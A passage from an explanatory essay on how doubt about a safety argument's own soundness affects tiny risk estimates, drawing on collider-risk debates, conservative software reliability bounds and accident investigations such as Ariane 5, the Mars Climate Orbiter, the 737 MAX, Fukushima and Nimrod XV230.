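Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's figure at face value. The estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. Even this much doubt about their method reduces the correction only tenfold, from a thousand times the reported figure to about a hundred times.

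### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. A model applies the theory to a particular problem, such as whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. To build that model, astronomers combine the theory with measured positions, speeds and masses, and decide whether to include the other planets. The calculations are the steps used to work out what the model implies.

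A theory or model does not have to be exactly true. It is adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the problem requires. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the three probabilities were 99.9, 99 and 99 percent, the argument would have about a 97.9 percent chance of being sound. The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds, because arithmetic can be right even when the model is wrong. But a rushed team may be careless about both the arithmetic and the model.

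The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 produced a yield of 15 megatons, although its designers at Los Alamos had predicted 4 to 8. The designers were leading experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high. They understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one fisherman died.

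Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a theory failure. From the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat, he calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years, which is more than a hundred times too low. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. A scientist who left it out today would be making a model error. Whether a model is adequate thus depends on the theory available, which is why the formula has P(M | T) rather than P(M).

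Calculation errors include the confused units that caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter and the leftover code that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket. Another, a bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language, went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

Each kind of error needs a different check. Repeating the arithmetic can reveal a calculation error. A separate estimate is better for finding a model error, as it is when checking a load takedown. A second team modelling Castle Bravo, for example, might have included lithium-7. No reviewer could have corrected Kelvin's theory before the discovery of radioactivity. Ord and colleagues complain that the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty covers the choices analysts know they are making but not the mistakes analysts make unknowingly.

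### How often arguments are wrong

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from other work. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 1 article in 16,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, close to the 1.6 percent error rate that Stewart found for small design tasks. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88 percent.

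These rates differ so much because they count different things. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding or copying, and few would have overturned a conclusion. The retraction rate is closer to what P(not A) is supposed to measure, but it leaves out serious flaws that nobody has found. On this evidence, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a careful argument, and 1 in a million would need special justification.

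In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) uses the same borrowed rates to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. The 1 in 10 figure is hard to justify because it depends on treating a rounding error as if it invalidated the whole assessment.

### A limit that depends on thirty steps

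In 1999, physicists had to defend a very small risk estimate when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start colliding gold nuclei. Some people feared that the collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

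Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physical laws ruled out a catastrophe at the collider. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, also used astronomical data to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and any dangerous strangelets these produced would eventually slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Dar and colleagues calculated from the observed rate of supernovae that the probability of a catastrophe was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

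Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The possible flaw would then add less than 2 in a billion to the risk only if P(X | not A) were below about 7 in 10 million. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because some errors would be harmless and others would have made the limit too high. But even a single step with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error would cast doubt on the figure.

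In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) had already looked for specific weak steps. He argued that astronomical data can limit the risk only when combined with assumptions about how strangelets behave. To claim that a risk is below some tiny value, physicists need at least that much confidence in every assumption. For example, the argument from supernovae assumes that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. If they decayed after a few years, a strangelet made at Brookhaven could still destroy the Earth, but almost none of those made in space would reach a star. A similar argument from the survival of the Moon depends on collisions involving iron. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold can produce strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit. Kent was playing devil's advocate, and his objections did not affect the theoretical arguments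 against strangelets.

A different gap remained in the arguments until the collider had been running for five years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that natural catastrophes of this kind are rare, because nobody could have observed anything else. People often make this inference. But even if such events typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be on a planet that had been lucky so far.

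This gap matters less for strangelets, because people on Earth would survive the explosion of a distant star and could count it. It matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom addressed that case using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space decayed often, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a habitable planet no more than about once in a billion years. They also assumed that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

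In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that this repair contained a fundamental error. If planets face a constant danger once they have formed, a planet's chance of surviving long enough to produce observers does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the danger. The inference works only if the danger also destroys places where planets would later have formed. Kent's objection is convincing for strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would destroy a region of space whether or not it yet contained a planet, so the repair is stronger for vacuum decay, where it was most needed. Kent also pointed out that on conservative assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion.

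### How small the risk would have to be

A very small probability can still be too large if the harm is great enough. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent converted the limit of 2 in a billion per year to 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. With 6 billion people at risk, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the figure is an upper limit and that the true risk may well be zero.

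The physicists sometimes misread their limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that time a limit of 2 in a billion per year adds up to 1, which rules out nothing. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, and withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent later guessed at how they had gone wrong. The Moon's survival would be astronomically unlikely if a disaster at the collider were nearly certain. But if the probability were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would still have had about a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size.

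For comparison, Kent used the British policy on radioactive waste, which called for reducing risks until the chance of killing a handful of people was below one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, this standard requires a risk of extinction below about 1 in 10^15 per year. Hardly any scientific argument deserves that much confidence, so the standard may seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world.

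Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world. As far as anyone can tell, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer for pencils, but it means that the reasoning applies only once someone has proposed a plausible mechanism, and that an experiment will seem as harmless as dropping the pencil if nobody has thought of the mechanism.

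Kent's more practical answer was that further theory and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the limits for the Brookhaven collider a great deal. If a strict standard proved impossible to apply consistently, people would have to reconsider it. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but said its supporters would then have to argue for that openly and could no longer call the risk negligible.

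### The most pessimistic assumption about a flaw

Assessors who do not want to guess P(X | not A) can set it to 1. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) does this for safety systems that act on demand, such as software that shuts down a reactor.

Suppose an expert has a doubt of x about whether the system's probability of failure on demand is below y. With probability 1 − x, the failure probability is at most y. With probability x, it could be anything up to 1. The worst case consistent with these beliefs puts it at exactly y in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected failure probability is at most

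y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

The question arose during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The plant's protection software was originally required to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review showed that this would be enough for the plant as a whole. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

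Setting x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x equal to 0.001 gives x ≈ 0.0009, so the expert would have needed about 99.91 percent confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000. With 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.0101, ten times worse than the figure the plant needed. A stronger claim about the system would not help. Even if y were zero, the bound would still equal x, so no one can support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 while holding a doubt larger than that.

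Bishop and colleagues admit that this result is too conservative to be of much practical use, since few experts believe that a system they have misjudged will fail every time. Successful tests make the bound more realistic. If an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, the bound is 0.0105 before any tests. One success rules out a system that always fails and lowers the bound to 0.0030. After 50 successes the bound is 0.00057, only slightly above 1 in 2,000. The worst case is then a system that fails about 1 time in 50, since it could plausibly pass all 50 tests and still fail often enough to affect the bound.

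However, no number of successful tests can bring the bound below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert states a further belief about the system's reliability. For example, if the expert also gives a 50 percent chance that the system has no faults, 1,000 successful tests reduce the bound to about 0.00019. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) responds to the criticism that such methods are too pessimistic by arguing that they can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow.

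The tests must resemble real use, and testers must be able to recognise a failure. Engineers can meet both conditions for shutdown software by simulating thousands of demands. For a catastrophe that depends on rare circumstances, they may have no comparable tests, and the bound then stays close to the original doubt about the analysis.

### Adding a second argument

Another way to reduce the doubt is to find a second argument for the same claim. If two arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being unsound and fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

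Suppose that both arguments depend on an assumption that has a 2 percent chance of being false. This assumption accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points of doubt in each argument. If it is true, each argument still has a probability of 0.03/0.98, or about 3.1 percent, of failing for other reasons. The probability that both are unsound is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031², or about 2.1 percent, which is more than eight times the figure for independent arguments. Adding more arguments that depend on the same assumption could never bring the joint doubt below 2 percent. If assessors know nothing about how two such arguments are related, the joint doubt could be as high as 5 percent.

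In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) study this problem for software. They compare a two-legged argument to a system with two components, either of which is enough by itself. They model the argument as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain statements affect which others, and with what probabilities. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood also start from engineers' experience of building a system in two different ways.

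A typical two-legged argument might combine testing with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If the testers use the same specification to decide which outputs are correct, an error in it undermines both legs, even though the two methods are very different. Listing the assumptions behind each leg is therefore more informative than counting the legs.

Like design checks, several reviews can all miss the same fault. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test. Johnson reports that the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said its designers had missed a very simple balance of forces, and that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. If each review had had an independent 90 percent chance of finding the fault, all four would have missed it only 1 time in 10,000. It is more likely that the reviewers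 shared a blind spot than that all four reviews were unlucky.

The argument that the LHC would not create a dangerous black hole went through several versions. Johnson recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could produce one. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. A CERN report of 2003 then relied on Hawking radiation, by which small black holes are thought to evaporate, but nobody had yet observed the effect, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it the following year.

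Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) therefore uses three layers of argument. It first argues that several physical theories imply the black holes would decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside planets and stars long ago and done visible damage. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

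This is stronger than three arguments that happen to agree, because the second and third assume that the earlier ones have failed. But the failure of one layer may still make the others more likely to fail. If each layer has a 1 percent chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if physics were strange enough to defeat the first layer, the others might also become doubtful. If each of them then had a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 400 in a million. Kent had made the same point about the strangelet arguments, noting that if the theory were wrong, the limits from astronomy might be wrong too.

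Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but Johnson reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10^40 in a talk. This was the probability that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The figure therefore depends on the model of white dwarfs and cosmic rays, and even a one in a trillion chance that the model is wrong would be vastly larger than 1 in 10^40.

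Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it was enough. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, then with a world population of 6.5 billion, the probability of catastrophe must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe given such a flaw, would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no substantive argument for so low a value. The three layers partly provide one, since each later layer gives a reason to expect safety even if the earlier ones are wrong, but they do not help with a mistake that affects all three.

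### Whether confidence figures can be trusted

To do any of these calculations, someone must express their doubt about the analysis as a number. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined methods for doing this across a whole safety case, 12 of them by Rushby's (2017) count. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Supporters of a method usually presented one example in which it gave a plausible answer. They seldom ran a controlled experiment or compared past confidence figures with what later happened.

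Graydon and Holloway also produced counterexamples, in which a method gives an unreasonable answer. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose a safety case needs ten subclaims to be true, and a method averages the confidence in them. If assessors are 99 percent confident in nine and know that the tenth is false, the average is still 89 percent, even though the case has failed.

When a safety case needs all its parts to hold, assessors can add up the doubts about each part to get an upper limit on the total doubt, whether or not those doubts are independent. An assumption shared by the parts can only make the true total smaller, but one shared by alternative arguments for the same claim makes their joint doubt larger. In slides on assurance cases, the security consultancy NCC Group (2024) says such a sum is for exploring trade-offs, not for delivering a verdict.

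Correct arithmetic does not make the individual estimates of doubt more accurate. Kent gives an extreme example from the Second World War. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the scientific analysis, or anything it could be derived from. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought the figure was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up.

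Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to quantify confidence in their AI safety case, but they thought the attempt improved the case. To make the estimates more repeatable, they replaced human experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may all overlook the same hazard.

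## Accidents that followed from a false model or false data

After an accident, investigators can often find out where an analysis was wrong, which assessors could only guess at beforehand. Their findings are easier to compare across industries with a common list of the places where an error can enter. Bloomfield and Rushby supply one in their account of how engineers build critical systems such as an aircraft's flight controls.

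### Eight steps from the environment to the assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the process into eight steps, which they admit are simplified. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Step | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world the system will work in, including the people and other systems it interacts with | Weather, aerodynamics, how often each sensor fails |
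| 2. System requirements | State what the system must achieve, but not how | An autopilot holds altitude within a set range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Search for circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | Constrain the system's behaviour and set acceptable failure rates | No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire suppression system can itself fail |
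| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | The rules for combining sensor readings |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and check it against the specification and safety requirements | Code review and testing |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps justify the top-level claim | The decision to put an aircraft into service |

An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover properties other than safety. If engineers discover a new hazard while writing the specification, they add it to the analysis and validate the requirements again.

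Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident involving modern aircraft has come from step 7, and that all of them trace to step 5 and often to earlier steps. They find this notable because the usual verification methods are elementary, mainly code reviews, automated checks of the program text and tests. But they name no accidents apart from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they cite no survey. The second half of the claim is partly true by definition. If a system meets all its safety requirements and still causes harm, the requirements must have missed a hazard, which is what a failure of step 5 means. The first half is more informative, because a single accident caused by software that broke its specification would refute it.

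Software played a central part in the Qantas flight 72 accident. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when it twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of three air-data units had begun to send false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers were programmed to ignore spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds after the first one. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, they treated it as valid data and lowered the nose.

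The computers followed their algorithm correctly, but its designers had not considered spikes spaced that way, so this part of the accident fits the claim. The investigators never established why the air-data unit sent the spikes, so nobody can assign that fault to a step.

### A factor of 4.45 in a data file

Verification does fail in other industries. The Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998, used flywheels to control its orientation. Small thrusters fired from time to time to slow the flywheels, and each firing nudged the craft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how large each nudge was.

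NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a file of thruster data in the wrong units. The specification required the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds, but the ground software gave it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

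The navigators planned for the craft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at the closest point on its first approach. It could survive a pass as low as 80 kilometres. During the last week, their estimate of the closest altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to 110. They later used corrected data and estimated that the craft had passed at 57 kilometres.

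Ordinary error bars would have given little warning, because the error had the same direction and factor at every firing. It added up with each firing, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed on the solar array, which stuck out on one side of the craft, and spun up the flywheels. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the craft over daily, but dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators' description of the craft was therefore also wrong, which is a fault in step 1.

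The units error itself belongs to step 7, because the specification was right and the program did not meet it. NASA (2009) likewise blames verification and validation for not confirming that the navigation software met its requirements. The error shows that the claim about aircraft does not hold for engineering in general, though it does not refute the claim for aircraft. The orbiter's onboard software did the same calculation in the correct units. The faulty program ran on the ground, where the team had too little training in recognising which software was critical to the mission. Engineers who misjudge what is critical may verify the wrong program most carefully.

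Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files until April 1999, but within a week of starting they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. They could not easily tell by how much, because their measurements showed only motion along the line between the craft and the Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. One of their three ways of calculating the course consistently put the craft closer to Mars than the others did. They discussed the discrepancies by email rather than through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

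The orbiter had been separately calculating its own velocity changes and sending them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's course but never carried it out, partly because nobody had prepared or tested the procedure.

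### Software beyond the range its designers had justified

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds after the start of the main engine sequence, although its software did what the specification required. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the break-up to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One routine aligned the instruments before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This served no purpose on Ariane 5, but on earlier rockets it had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which the launch team used once, in 1989.

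The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the computer shut down as specified.

The designers had looked for this kind of failure and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements and specification.

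The backup was an identical unit running the same software. Such a backup protects against random hardware failures, but on the same trajectory both units were bound to fail. The backup stopped about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

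The Board found that the Ariane programme habitually guarded only against random hardware failures and treated software as correct until someone showed that it was faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

The error entered at step 1 because the description of the environment left out the trajectory. Neither the validation of the requirements nor the later tests caught it. Engineers tested the unit under harsher physical conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with an Ariane 5 trajectory. When they simulated whole flights, they replaced both units with software models, in part because they considered the real ones already qualified. The Board accepted their reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on the unit's qualification alone or on its previous use. A ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight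 would have exposed the failure.

The Board blamed specification and design errors in the software. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a system engineering case, and *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) also disputes that poor software engineering was the real cause. The eight steps support this view, because a programmer working from the specification could not have known how quickly the new rocket would gain speed. But the Board also reported the missing trajectory, so the dispute is mainly about whose mistake it was.

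Nobody appears to have warned that this variable would overflow. The source code contained no explanation for leaving it unprotected, and the Board judged that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

### One sensor and the pilots' reaction

The false assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents was about people. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS took that angle from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

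Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a familiar kind of fault and counter it within about four seconds. Its engineers therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which meant they did not have to make the system withstand the failure of one sensor. In the accidents, the false sensor reading set off several other warnings at once, and MCAS started again after the pilots had corrected it.

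Much of the calculated safety depended on those four seconds. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously high reading once in a million flight hours. If pilots fail to cope once in 1,000 times, the risk is one in a billion per hour, the usual limit for catastrophic failures. If they fail half the time, the risk is 500 times that limit, with the same estimate for the sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of failed requirements validation, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor. The description of the pilots, who are part of the system's environment, was also wrong. Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the analysis years before the crashes. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and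 judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

### A design-basis tsunami of 6.1 metres

The design basis of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station underestimated the tsunami hazard. The original design-basis tsunami was 3.1 metres high, based on the wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. By 2009 the operator, TEPCO, had raised the figure to 6.1 metres. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a wide margin.

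After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down and the emergency generators started, much as the designers intended. The tsunami then rose to about 14 or 15 metres at the site and flooded the basements that housed most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO's estimate rested largely on earthquakes in the historical record, which contained no great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had said one could happen anywhere along the offshore trench. TEPCO's engineers applied that assumption in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers thought the assumption was not established well enough to act on and asked for further study. The company reported the figure to the regulator four days before the disaster.

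The 2008 calculation showed that, under a different but defensible description of the trench, the water would rise well above the reactors' ground level. It did not forecast the event accurately, because the actual earthquake was much larger than the one the panel had described. The mistake was in steps 1 and 3, the description of the environment and the choice of hazards, so testing the generators more often would not have revealed it.

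### An aircraft that everyone considered safe anyway

The Nimrod safety case took its conclusion for granted. RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that had no fire suppression system. Design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

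The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the loss, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the loss. Because the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", and they treated the task as paperwork.

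Thirty years without a fire of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if nothing about the aircraft or its use had changed, it would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fleet's chance of such a fire was below about 1 in 10 per year (0.905 to the power of 30 is about 0.05). But the aircraft had grown old, the RAF was flying them harder from the late 1990s, and the permanent in-flight refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during such refuelling the most likely source of the fuel.

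The safety case did list the fire hazard, as H73. BAE Systems left 40 percent of all hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both, but the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, told the inquest that his team had graded an explosion in that bay as improbable, and that the higher grade it deserved would have led to further action.

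Step 3 partly worked, because somebody had recorded the hazard. The process failed at step 5, when the team judged whether the existing controls were enough, and at step 8, when three organisations accepted the finished case. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were early warnings, but they raised no alarm. An official report in 1998 described a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The people at the fleet's home base were the most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, none of them helped write the safety case and very few knew it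 existed.

He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risks rather than start by assuming safety. He found the same complaints in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Which errors a better estimate could have exposed

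Of these accidents, the Nimrod explosion is the one a better probability estimate would have been most likely to prevent. The hazard was already listed, and the leaks and the ruptured duct were evidence about how often fuel and heat might meet. An analyst who used that evidence could hardly have called the explosion improbable.

At Fukushima, an estimate could have helped if it had given some weight to the disputed description of the trench. The 2002 panel put the chance of a great tsunami earthquake in any one stretch of the trench at about 6 percent in 30 years. If TEPCO had thought the panel only 10 percent likely to be right, and had given no weight to any other source of a large wave, the estimate would still have been 0.6 percent in 30 years, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. A common target for severe core damage at existing reactors is 1 in 10,000 per year. TEPCO could have seen a problem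 without believing the panel, as long as it included the panel's model in the calculation. Instead, the managers kept to one model until others had settled the question, which in effect gave the alternative a probability of zero.

The safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Simulator trials could have replaced that figure with a range of reaction times, but only if someone had doubted the model enough to treat the pilots' response as uncertain and include the other alarms in the trials.

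Estimating random failures, however accurately, would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5 or the Mars orbiter. The overflow was close to certain on any normal Ariane 5 flight, and the units were wrong in every record in the file. To catch these errors, somebody had to compare the analysis with something outside it, such as the new rocket's trajectory or the orbiter's own data. That takes less insight than finding an unknown hazard. For Ariane 5, asking which flight path the safety margin referred to would have been enough.

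In each of the five errors, someone in the project had the missing information or could have obtained it. The early failures from metal fatigue were different, because the whole profession did not yet understand the problem. TEPCO's managers considered a specific warning and put off acting on it. The Mars navigators took their own doubts seriously but could not resolve them. On Ariane 5, engineers knew that an overflow was possible and wrongly thought they had ruled it out. That kind of error is harder to catch, because anyone who raised the question would have heard that the team had already dealt with it.

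### The systems that did not fail

Like surveys of collapsed buildings, accident reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often an unexamined model turns out to be adequate. A gross error can invalidate a safety analysis without making the system very dangerous. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected variable and never had this failure, because its trajectory kept the value within the limit. The Qantas flight was the only known case in which the flaw in the Airbus algorithm pitched an aircraft down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

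After an accident, investigators search the project's emails and reports and usually find that someone was worried. Nobody searches the files of successful projects as carefully. Suppose 5 projects in 1,000 end in an accident, and all 5 had received a warning, but so had 500 of the other 995. The accident rate among projects that received a warning is then about 1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for all projects. A warning may still deserve an answer, particularly if a test is cheap, but the manager who set it aside was less reckless than the accident report suggests.

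Deciding at which step an error occurred also takes judgment. The rules for the Mars inquiry defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled, and NASA named one root cause and eight contributing causes. Under another definition, the inquiry might have started from the decision to stop flipping the spacecraft. Finding out how common such errors are would require re-examining a random sample of safety analyses, including those for systems that have never had an accident.

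## How safety cases search for faults that would invalidate them

The Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter teams could have obtained the information they needed, but nothing required anyone to compare it with the analysis. Methods for building safety cases are meant to force such comparisons before a system goes into use. Engineers search for hazards, write down their assumptions, state the conditions under which each step of the argument holds, and then look for reasons a step might fail.

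### Searching for hazards

The plant with two backup pumps is simple enough to illustrate two common methods. Suppose both pumps draw water from one tank and feed the same pipe. When normal cooling stops, a controller starts pump A. If a flow sensor in the pipe then reads low, the controller starts pump B.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, takes one part of the design at a time. The team combines a property of that part, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "less" and "reverse". It then works out what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Part of the worksheet for the pumps might look like this:

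| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the plant | Empty tank; both pumps fail | Plant overheats | Add a low-level alarm to the tank |
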